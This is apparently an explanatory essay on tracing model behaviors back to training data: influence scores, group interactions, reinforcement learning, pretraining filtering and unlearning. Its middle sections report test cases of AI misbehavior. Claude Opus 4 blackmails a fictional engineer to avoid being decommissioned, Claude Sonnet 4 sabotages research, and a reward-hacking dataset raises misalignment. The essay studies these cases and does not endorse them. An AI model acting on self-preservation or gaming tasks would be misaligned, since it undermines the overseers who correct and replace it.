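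Heidari and colleagues show how the share relates to the effect of removing one source. Suppose each of the other sources is present with probability t, and let $g(t)$ be the average effect of adding source i. For a blog and a Dr. Bold file, this gives

$$g_{\text{blog}}(t)=38-36t\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_{\text{Bold}}(t)=38t$$

At t = 1, all the other sources are present, so $g$ is the drop from removing source i alone, which is 2 points for a blog and 38 for a Dr. Bold file. At t = 0, none of the others are present, so $g$ is the effect of source i by itself, which is 38 points for a blog and 0 for a Dr. Bold file. The Shapley share is the average of $g$ over all values of t. As t increases, $g$ falls for redundant sources and rises for synergistic ones, and averaging hides this difference. A developer deciding what to delete therefore learns more from the values of $g$ at t = 0 and t =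 1 than from the Shapley share.

### Clean data that made bad data worse

Dr. Bold may seem contrived, but researchers in the Anthropic Fellows program and their colleagues have found a similar effect in which one of the two sources is harmless. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant games the test for a task instead of doing the task well. A distinctive instruction accompanied every bad example. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary instruction. The researchers then asked unrelated questions under the distinctive instruction:

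| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Bad examples only | 6.7% |
| Bad and clean examples | 15.7% |

All the training sets were the same size, so the mixture led to more harmful behavior with fewer bad examples. Under the ordinary instruction, the model trained on the mixture behaved about as well as the untrained one. The rates for the fine-tuned models are the highest each run reached during training, so they may be somewhat exaggerated, but this applies to both kinds of training data.

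Two ordinary tests would mislead an investigator here. Training on the bad examples alone would nearly rule them out as the source of the harmful behavior. Removing the clean examples, which are the model's own harmless answers, from the mixture would probably lower the rate of that behavior by about nine points, making them look like the source.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. It predicts bad behavior from two features, the kind of task and the distinctive instruction, and training has to decide how much weight to give each. A simplified version shows the idea. Let the task feature have size 3 and the instruction size 1, because the task affects much more of the text. If bad behavior equals 1 on the bad examples, the weights must satisfy

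$$3w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{instruction}}=1$$

Many pairs of weights fit the bad examples. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, favors the smallest pair, which is 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the instruction. An unrelated question under the distinctive instruction contains only the instruction feature, so its predicted bad behavior is 0.1. Adding clean examples, which contain the same task without the bad behavior, forces the task's weight to 0. The instruction's weight must then be 1 to fit the bad examples, which raises the prediction for the unrelated question from 0.1 to 1. The clean examples have this effect, despite containing no bad behavior, because they rule out the task as an explanation for the bad examples.

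If this is right, clean data should matter only when it provides a contrast. When the team used math word problems as the clean data, the misalignment rate was 6.0%, no higher than with bad examples alone. A small image classifier showed the same pattern. It learned a hidden error when its training data included correctly labeled pictures of the kinds the team had mislabeled, but not when the data instead included the same number of other correctly labeled pictures.

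The regression model is still only a hypothesis, and it cannot explain why a large enough set of bad examples sometimes passes on a trait without any clean data. The language-model experiments show that a file can pass a safety test on its own and still cause harm in a larger training set. They used two small models and data the researchers designed for the experiments, so they do not show how often ordinary datasets interact in this way.

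### Images with no single source

Redundancy is likely to increase as datasets grow, because more examples can stand in for any one of them. Zheng Dai and David Gifford at MIT measured this for image generators in a *Nature Communications* paper, described in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). They built each generator from many small models, each trained on a different subset of the data. They then switched off every small model trained on a certain picture, which showed exactly what the generator would have produced without it and required no retraining.

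For each generated image, the researchers recorded the largest change that removing any one piece of training data could cause. Across 24 generators, with training sets ranging from 256 to more than 160,000 pictures, this change shrank steadily as the training set grew. In large datasets, they could often remove any single picture, or everything by one artist, without changing the result. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reproduces an example from a model trained on the work of 744 artists, with each artist removed in turn.

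Dai and Gifford checked two simpler explanations for the decline. The unusual design might have weakened each picture's influence, so they also trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets and found the same decline. One picture is also a smaller fraction of a larger dataset, but the decline persisted when they removed the same fraction of each dataset.

Dai argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change an image, that data didn't affect it, and that if this is true of every piece, it makes little sense to attribute the image to any of them. The measurements are convincing, but they don't support this conclusion. By the same reasoning, neither blog would have much to do with the reckless medical advice. Removing any one of 744 artists may change nothing, but removing all of them would leave the model with no art to learn from. The study shows that many images have no single necessary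 source. Semafor suggests that an image might still resemble a Picasso after all of Picasso's work is removed. Paintings by artists with a similar style could explain that.

According to MIT, it is still unknown whether the same decline occurs in large language models. The choice of group matters a great deal, at least for recited text, because deleting only the exact copies of a passage worked far less well than deleting the near-copies too.

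### Reinforcement learning

Examples also interact in reinforcement learning, where removing an early answer changes the answers the model later learns from. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing attribution methods miss this because they assume a fixed dataset.

The effect on later data may be small. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated influence with and without this effect on two simulated robot tasks, then compared both estimates with the results of retraining in which the model collected new data. Including the effect raised the correlation with retraining from 0.191 to 0.192 on one task and left it at 0.218 on the other. But the test covered only two rounds of training, and neither estimate predicted the results well. In a separate experiment with a simulated moon lander, some data that looked harmful within its own round proved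 helpful after further training.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behavior in a small Qwen model so that its source would be known. The test system, BehaviorTrace, first fine-tuned the model on ten examples that taught it to answer one nonsense word with another. Reinforcement learning then gave a bonus to some of the answers that contained the second word. The bonus depended on the ten examples, presumably because training can't reward a word the model never writes. The two sources worked together, as the Dr. Bold files did, and the fine-tuning examples determined what the reinforcement learning answers could contain.

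In a closely matched earlier version of the experiment, removing the boosted answers and retraining lowered the behavior rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers did not change the rate. The contrast is clear, but each rate comes from only 20 test prompts, so a 15-point drop is three answers. With one seed, the rate was still about 65% without the boosted answers, because the initial fine-tuning had already taught the model much of the behavior.

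Gradient methods did not reliably find the boosted answers. The training algorithm compares four answers to the same prompt. If one gets a bonus, the update makes that answer more likely and the other three less likely. If all four get the same reward, none is better than average and the group has no effect. An answer's contribution to training therefore depends on the other three answers.

Because bonuses create differences within a group, they also make the gradient larger. Nautiyal ranked training steps by gradient size, without specifying a behavior. Across the three seeds, 42%, 40% and 39% of the top-ranked answers were boosted. For the best gradient method that looked for the behavior, the figures were 40%, 39% and 42%, and chance was about 9%. The methods had mostly found the steps where the model learned something, not the answers that taught the behavior. Scores for individual answers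 were no more reliable, since the conclusion changed between seeds and, for one model, when Nautiyal generated a new sample of answers.

### Adding up scores for a group

Investigators can sometimes compare groups of examples by adding up the individual scores in each group. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. The influence estimates for removing the 3 and the 10 are +0.25 and −1.5, which add up to −1.25. Removing both actually lowers the mean by 2.5, to 1.5. The total is half the true shift for every pair of these numbers, so it still ranks the pairs correctly.

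Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found much the same in real datasets. Their summed estimates were often far from the true size of a group's effect but correlated well with it. They also showed that this correlation need not hold in general.

Adding up individual effects is likely to fail for redundant groups. Suppose the developer with the two blogs also has a third source, and removing it lowers the rate by 5 points. The blogs' individual effects add up to 4 points, so the third source would rank above the pair, even though removing both blogs lowers the rate by 40 points. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that groups of related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

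Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested sums on groups of similar examples, using six combinations of dataset and model. The correlation with retraining was strong for handwritten digits but close to zero in the hardest cases. They point out that the sum comes from the straight-line approximation in the influence formula and not from how retraining behaves. Their correction adds a curvature term:

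$$\Delta f\approx\nabla f^{\top}\delta_S+\tfrac12\,\delta_S^{\top}H_f\,\delta_S$$

Here $\delta_S$ is the estimated change in the weights when the group is removed, and $H_f$ is the curvature of the query. Suppose the query has gradient −2 and curvature 1, and removing either of two examples moves a single weight by −1. Each removal alone raises the query's loss by 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Removing both moves the weight by −2 and raises the loss by 4 + 2 = 6, which exceeds the sum of the separate increases by 1 because of the interaction. Including this term improved the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67.

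Ignoring interactions also led to poor choices of training data. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune a Llama model and averaged its scores on seven tasks. The model averaged 57.3 when trained on the examples with the highest individual influence, 63.0 on a random selection, and 66.9 on a selection that included the interaction term. High-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so a selection based on individual scores can consist largely of examples that teach the model the same thing.

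Good results on random removals are therefore weak support for adding up scores. MAGIC predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data almost perfectly, but a random 1% contains both of two particular examples only about once in 10,000 draws, and it would almost never contain a whole set of redundant examples. *STRIDE* (2026) states the additive assumption and reports that a small fraction of examples accounted for most of the influence in its datasets. That makes the scores easier to estimate, but it doesn't make them additive. The scores aren't additive in either invented case, even though two sources account for the whole effect.

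*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proposes recalculating the scores after each removal, which partly solves the problem. Once the developer has removed one blog, the effect of removing the other rises from 2 points to 38. But an early choice can also prevent the search from finding the most influential set. In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) give an example with a line fitted to five points. The point with the most influence on its own does not belong to the most influential set of three, so a search that starts by removing it cannot find that set. They present a fast way to find the best set exactly, but it works for certain regression estimates and not for a language model's behavior.

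The more direct approach is to retrain on different combinations and fit a model that allows for interactions. Heidari and colleagues did this for a small reasoning task with 24 groups of data, which included interchangeable sources for each of two necessary facts. They trained on 1,024 of the roughly 16.8 million possible combinations. Their best model's prediction error on new combinations was 89% lower than that of a model that only added up the groups' contributions. The advantage was smaller in more ordinary fine-tuning tasks, and few developers could afford a thousand runs of a large model. But three suspected files have only eight combinations, so a developer using five seeds for each combination could measure every interaction in 40 runs.

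## Tracing a behavior back to pretraining

Forty training runs are feasible when the suspected sources are small fine-tuning files. When the suspected source is part of the pretraining text, every run repeats pretraining, the longest stage of training, which few developers could afford to do even once for a large model. Investigators therefore rely on indirect evidence, as Anthropic did when it tried to explain why its models resorted to blackmail.

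In tests reported in 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The model was acting as an agent that could read a company's emails and send its own. In one such scenario, the emails revealed that a man named Kyle was about to decommission the model and was having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that decommissioning would stop them from pursuing their assigned goal of serving American interests. In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed the behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving.

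A word search does little to check this claim, because a threat to expose an affair could come from stories about hostile AIs without sharing a phrase with any of them.

### Three explanations for the blackmail

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, list the explanations that Anthropic considered:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behavior.
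- Training for other purposes, such as coding, had generalized badly.
- The safety training had a gap. It did not cover situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The team now thinks a gap in harmlessness training is largely responsible for the blackmail. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. According to the team, a model given the blackmail scenario treats it as the start of a dramatic story and does what it predicts an AI in such a story would do.

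This explanation combines the claim that safety training left a gap with the claim that stories about hostile AIs filled it. The evidence for the gap is considerably better.

### Names, stories and reinforcement learning

In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of Claude, although the rate was still quite high under its own name. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that the model reverts to expectations from before that training when it plays a different character.

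The result is some evidence against the idea that safety training rewarded the behavior, because that training would have taught it to Claude in particular. But it does not show where the older expectations came from. A bad habit learned from coding tasks might also be weaker under the name Claude, the only name that safety training had covered.

The researchers then had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The stories were clearly fictional and were not about blackmail. The researchers trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on generic chat transcripts. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained on the transcripts alone.

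Another set of about 12,000 stories showed AIs with what the team calls good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large collection of positive stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Finally, the team followed four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. Three had been trained on documents about the constitution. Alignment improved in all four versions, and those three remained better aligned than the fourth. The team takes this as evidence that neither safety training nor the rest of Claude's training had caused the blackmail.

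However, the experiment used only reinforcement learning tasks that train for harmlessness. If those tasks had been accidentally rewarding blackmail, blackmail should have become more common, so the result weakens that explanation. But the result cannot rule out harm from coding or other tasks.

### Why a cure does not identify the cause

None of these experiments removed a story about an evil AI from the training data. They measured the effect of adding good examples, which can lower the behavior rate whatever caused the behavior. The first two rows below use Anthropic's figures, and the last row is invented:

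| Training data | Blackmail rate if hostile-AI stories are the source | Blackmail rate if thrillers about people are the source |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 65% | 65% |
| With constitutional documents and good-AI stories | 19% | 19% |
| Without hostile-AI stories | 20% | 63% |

Anthropic's result fits both columns equally well. The thrillers are a serious possibility because the scenario combines a goal, a threat and a secret, and a model could have learned how characters act in that situation from fiction without AI.

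Other remedies in the same paper worked without any stories. Training on only 3 million tokens of chats in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior on three tests, including blackmail, from 22% to about 1%. Adding tool descriptions to the harmlessness tasks produced a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools. These remedies all made safety training broader, so their success is good evidence that the training had a gap, but much weaker evidence about which pretraining text filled it.

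A fix can also stop the behavior in a test without correcting the underlying problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to the blackmail scenario, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those dilemmas, it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models.

The story experiment would be more informative with a comparison group trained on other fiction. Its baseline model had no extra training, so the comparison does not show which feature of the stories mattered. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure what the stories need to contain and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

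There is still a good case for Anthropic's reading. The baseline model already misbehaved after pretraining and limited fine-tuning, without the full course of reinforcement learning. Models from other companies, which had different safety training but were presumably trained on much of the same internet text, also took harmful actions in these scenarios. The positive stories also changed behavior in situations they never described, which suggests that what a model has learned about how AI characters behave affects how it acts when it plays one. Pretraining is the obvious place to learn this, and science fiction has many machines that turn on their makers. The influence scores for the assistant that objected to being shut down also support this reading, since the top passage was about a ship's computer pleading for its life.

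The fine-tuning transcripts are a weak point in this case because some of them came from the data Anthropic used to train its released models. If a model prone to blackmail wrote those transcripts, they could have passed on the tendency, as a Gemma model's ordinary answers did in Conmy's experiments.

Anthropic said that it "believed" the source was internet text, and the paper says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Some press accounts dropped these qualifications and reported that evil portrayals of AI had caused the blackmail. The experiment behind the fall from 65% to 19% added new text and left the old stories in place, so the fall does not prove that those portrayals were the cause.

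### Pretraining with and without text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing removal experiment. It compared models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. The team pretrained its own models, but for the baseline it reused a pretrained model from a project on filtering out dangerous knowledge.

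The team made the filtered version by using a word list to remove most text about AI (9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the later data) and replacing it with repeats of other documents. For other versions, it kept the original text and added synthetic documents about AIs that behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1% of the training data. In some cases, the team added the synthetic documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end of training, where they made up half of the tokens.

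Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. For example, a model asked to design its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each. The team held out the other 1,503 questions to test whether the effect generalized. It then gave all the models the same post-training, fine-tuning them on 2.15 million conversations and training them on preferences between answers.

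The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The last column uses the same questions as the first, with no description of the assistant in the prompt.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | Before post-training, held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
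| Bad AIs added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Good AIs added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

The filtered model is the most relevant to Anthropic's claim. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of harmful choices by 14 points on the first set of questions and 18 points on the held-out set. This is direct evidence that something in that text makes a pretrained model more likely to choose harmful actions.

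It is unclear which text was responsible. The word list matched any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". The filter therefore removed safety research and ordinary news, such as a report about a university discussion of military ethics, along with text about evil machines. The team also did not test removing an equal amount of text about another technical subject.

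Guessing may account for part of the difference. A model that guesses between two options picks the misaligned one 50% of the time, and the unfiltered model's rate was not far from that, at 44.7%. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favor an answer because of its position, which would pull its score toward 50% because the team averaged over both orders. The filtered model may have done better partly because it responded more to the content of the options.

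Post-training reduced the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models to about 4 points. The difference was about 10 points when the prompt said "You are an AI assistant." Claude had been through far more post-training than these models before it blackmailed anyone, so the remaining effect of its pretraining text could be even smaller, or larger in situations that its safety training did not cover.

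The effect of documents about bad AIs depended on when they were added. When they were present throughout training, they raised the misalignment rate by 6 points on the questions they covered and had almost no effect on the others. After post-training, that model's rate was 8 points below the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make the behavior easier to correct in post-training. When the team added such documents only at the end, the rate rose sharply and was still 11 points above the baseline after post-training.

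Adding documents about good AIs lowered the rate by 36 points, to 9%, while removing text about AI lowered it by only 14. Most of the improvement from the added documents survived post-training, and it also survived further training on Python code and multiple-choice questions. The documents also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. If the same holds for Claude in the blackmail case, anyone who infers the harm done by negative stories from the success of Anthropic's positive ones will greatly overestimate it.

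Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the synthetic documents, which were short, dense and closely related to the test. This is in some tension with Anthropic's good results from stories that were not about its tests. Tice and colleagues suggest that models of this size may be unable to apply lessons from gentle fiction to high-stakes decisions.

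These experiments used one seed per condition, and the error bars cover only differences in prompt wording. The models chose between two written options rather than taking actions. They were too weak to be tested with emails and tools, and had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The study shows that pretraining text about AI can affect a model's stated choices, but not that such text made Claude blackmail anyone.

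### Substitutes for full retraining

Using a smaller model is the most direct way to make retraining affordable. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of processor time to train, at a cost of roughly $35,000. With a smaller model, investigators can remove the suspected text and retrain, but they have to assume that a larger model would respond the same way. Some behaviors, including blackmail by an agent, may not be testable in the smaller model.

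Continued training is much quicker because it starts from a finished model. Anthropic used it for the positive stories. It can show what new text does, but it cannot remove text the model has already read. It can also give the wrong answer about the effect of the same text in pretraining. Adding documents about bad AIs at the end made Tice and colleagues' post-trained model more misaligned than the baseline, while including them from the start made it less misaligned, although this difference could be due to the random seed.

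Another option is to repeat only the later stages of training from different starting points. Rosser and colleagues suspected that Olmo 3's everyday habits came from before fine-tuning, so they went back to a version that had not yet trained on specialized data such as mathematics and code. After longer fine-tuning, it showed mostly the same habits. Removing suspected fine-tuning documents reduced the habits somewhat more than it had from the later starting point, especially the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid, so some of that habit may come from the specialized data. But even from the later starting point, their shortened fine-tuning produced a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model, so it was an imperfect copy of the original process.

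Unlearning is an attempt to undo the effect of chosen text on a trained model. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used it in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* to test where Olmo 3's social reasoning comes from. They first used TrackStar to score 5.68 million documents for their influence on four tests. Scores for individual documents were too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them over 576 categories, each combining a topic and a format. Literature, writing about social life, and question-and-answer pages had more influence on the social reasoning test, while technical documentation had more influence on the other three.

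To make the model forget some documents, the team trained it on two sets at once. Let $g_r$ be the gradient of the loss on text the model should retain, and $g_f$ the gradient on text it should forget. Each training step moves against

$$g=\frac{g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert}-\frac{g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert}$$

If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the losses by about

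$$\Delta L_r=-\eta\lVert g_r\rVert(1-\cos\varphi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta L_f=+\eta\lVert g_f\rVert(1-\cos\varphi)$$

The model gets better at predicting the retained text and worse at predicting the documents chosen for unlearning. When the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, $\cos\varphi$ is close to 1 and hardly anything changes, so documents that teach much the same things as the retained text are difficult to unlearn. The team normally stopped when the model predicted the chosen documents as poorly as it had predicted scrambled versions of them at the start.

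For each of 24 topics, the researchers compared forgetting the 200 most influential documents with forgetting 200 random documents on the same topic, using three seeds. On SocialIQA, a test of everyday social situations, forgetting the influential documents typically lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more than forgetting the random ones. The difference was only 0.2 points for scientific knowledge and for social science knowledge, and the social science result could easily be due to chance. For scientific reasoning, forgetting the random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

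This is reasonable evidence that the scores found text that matters for social reasoning, though the effect is small for a model that started at 80% accuracy. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not identify individual documents as causes or explain how they shaped the model. Different categories also mattered when the team studied models trained on other collections. The whole project took about 37,000 hours of processor time, more than pretraining one of Tice and colleagues' models, although Olmo 3 was trained on about ten times as much text as those models.

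The Georgia Tech team trained a finished model to predict certain documents badly. It did not delete anything from the training data, although Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes the experiment as a test of what happens if researchers "deleted the data that most shaped an ability". Training a model this way may damage related abilities that it learned elsewhere, or hide what it learned without removing it. A model that had never read those documents might also have learned the same skill from others. Ai2 also describes research by Aravind Krishnan, Siva Reddy and Marius Mosbach, who found that facts are harder to erase if they appeared often in pretraining, and that whether unlearning seems to have worked depends on the measure.

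The same difficulty would probably arise with Claude, because stories about hostile machines are so common. Anthropic could have one copy of a model unlearn a large set of these stories and, for comparison, have another copy unlearn the same number of thrillers about people. If blackmail fell much further in the first copy, that would support Anthropic's reading better than the positive stories do. It would still be unclear whether the first copy had lost its inclination to blackmail or only its ability to continue that kind of story.

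## What evidence justifies removing data

Anthropic made blackmail by its models much rarer without proving where the behavior came from. Developers are often similarly unsure whether the training data they suspect caused a harmful behavior, and the evidence they need before removing that data depends on their reason for removing it.

Some text, such as private medical records, should not be in the training data whether or not it changed the model's behavior. A match is therefore enough to justify removing it once someone confirms that the matching text is private. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes developers who removed sensitive personal information from all of their pretraining text, along with near-duplicates that make memorization more likely. Neither step required evidence that the text had influenced a model. However, deleting a record only keeps it out of models trained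 on the data afterward.

A developer may instead want to keep a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a weapon. Thousands of documents may contain parts of that information, and the developer doesn't have to show that any single one is responsible. The developer needs to compare models trained with and without the filtered text to show that the filter as a whole reduces the model's knowledge of the subject without losing much else.

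Removing data to end a behavior requires the strongest evidence, because it assumes that the data causes the behavior, and a text's content can be a poor guide to its effect. Training on lists of numbers has passed misalignment from one model to another, and a leaflet warning against a dangerous act can look like a source of it. The developer therefore needs to show that removing the whole suspected set reduces the behavior more than removing random data does.

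### Withholding dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested whether filtering could keep 6.9-billion-parameter models from learning about biological threats. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Their stronger filter removed every training document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a later stage. A weaker version passed the flagged documents in the later stage to a classifier and removed only about 5%. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

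The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Their general knowledge did not appear to decline. They also resisted acquiring the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of training on text about biological threats, over ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

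The stronger filter was only a word list. Word matching worked here because technical knowledge has a distinctive vocabulary, and the team trained new models to check the result. Many of the removed documents were probably harmless, but removing them barely lowered scores on the tests of general ability.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information cannot by itself guarantee that a model will relearn it slowly, and that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* reflects how the weights happened to be scaled. Kyle O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, has since written that filtering alone is not enough to make openly released models safe, and worries that companies treat it as sufficient.

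In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on a test of weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss. This result comes from one of several filter settings, so a new test might show a somewhat smaller effect.

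The team also found that a classifier's accuracy in spotting harmful text did not predict how well it would work as a filter. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the compared classifiers at separating artificial harmful documents from harmless ones. But adding it as a second step to a smaller classifier produced a filter that slightly raised the model's score on the weapons test, so a developer who had skipped the retraining would have chosen the wrong filter. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

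In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing individual tokens from training data with removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to about a 30-fold reduction in computation. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. Its scores fell slightly in biology, the closest subject, but not in other sciences or the humanities. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

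Filtering may remove much less of a skill if the model can also learn it from ordinary text. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its openly released model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model. The removal reduced the model's hacking ability, but its other improvements added far more than the removal took away. General coding skill probably explains much of that gain.

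Such comparisons are rarely made public because few outsiders can afford to pretrain a model twice. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI has said it filters hazardous biological knowledge from pretraining data. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies reveal very little about their pretraining.

### Removing toxic text can backfire

Filtering has worked less well for toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They tried several ways of making the trained models less toxic. The table gives average toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, for models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%.

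| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO (training on preferences) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

After any of these treatments, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it. An investigator who measured the models only right after pretraining would conclude that the 4chan text was harmful.

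Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the clean model's, so comparing them at similar levels of damage is fairer. The 4chan model was still much less toxic in that comparison. With medium steering, it had a toxicity of 8.2 and a loss of 2.85 on ordinary text, while the clean model with strong steering had a toxicity of 19.8 and a loss of 2.88.

Li and colleagues think that a model with few examples of toxicity represents it poorly. A network has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions for its activity, so some concepts must overlap. The team measures the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

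$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length 1, so if toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, moving the activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along some unrelated concept, which damages other abilities. In a tiny artificial network, entanglement fell as the number of examples of a rare pattern grew. In the language models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the internal activity more accurately after the models were trained on 4chan.

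The experiment has weaknesses. Adding 4chan also gave the model more text in total, and the experiment did not test an equal amount of text from a politer forum. The team trained only two models for each mixture. Toxicity under steering also rose again when more than 10% of the text came from 4chan.

To reconcile this with their own results, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model trained without them lacks it. A tendency such as rudeness requires no special knowledge, and a model may need examples of it to learn what to avoid. Rathi and Radford add that a model can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting unfamiliar words, whereas toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a hostile way. Their model trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many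 other questions. When they removed whole documents instead of tokens, the model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

Removing data at random can be harmful. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 raised its score on an automated misalignment audit by 0.13. Removing a random half of the data first led to an increase of 0.21, and using a targeted filter instead led to an increase of 0.09. The 0.12 difference between the two indicates how well the filter chose what to remove, but a developer who used the filter would reduce the increase by only 0.04 compared with removing nothing.

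### A decision with numbers

Both comparisons matter in the invented case of the model that gives reckless medical advice. The developer earlier trained five models with the advice column's 300 answers and five without them, and leaving them out lowered the average rate of reckless advice from 45% to 31%. The developer now trains five more models, this time leaving out 300 random answers from the rest of the data instead. Their rates are 42%, 46%, 40%, 47% and 45%, an average of 44%.

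Removing the column lowered the rate by 13 points more than removing random answers did. Runs of both kinds have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.9^2}{5}+\frac{2.9^2}{5}}\approx 1.8$$

With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 standard errors, or roughly 4 points, each way, so the true difference is probably between 9 and 17 points.

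Each trial run costs $200, so the 15 runs cost $3,000. Retraining the product and repeating its safety tests would cost $40,000. Before looking at the results, the developer decided to remove the column only if the low end of the interval was at least 5 points and the model lost no more than 2 points on a test of medical knowledge. The table shows the actual result in the first row, followed by three other possible results.

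| Result | Rate without the column | Rate without random answers | Difference (95% interval) | Medical test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | 31% | 44% | 13 (9 to 17) | −0.8 | Remove |
| Random removal nearly as good | 31% | 33% | 2 (−2 to 6) | −0.8 | Keep |
| Small effect | 40% | 44% | 4 (0 to 8) | −0.8 | Run more seeds |
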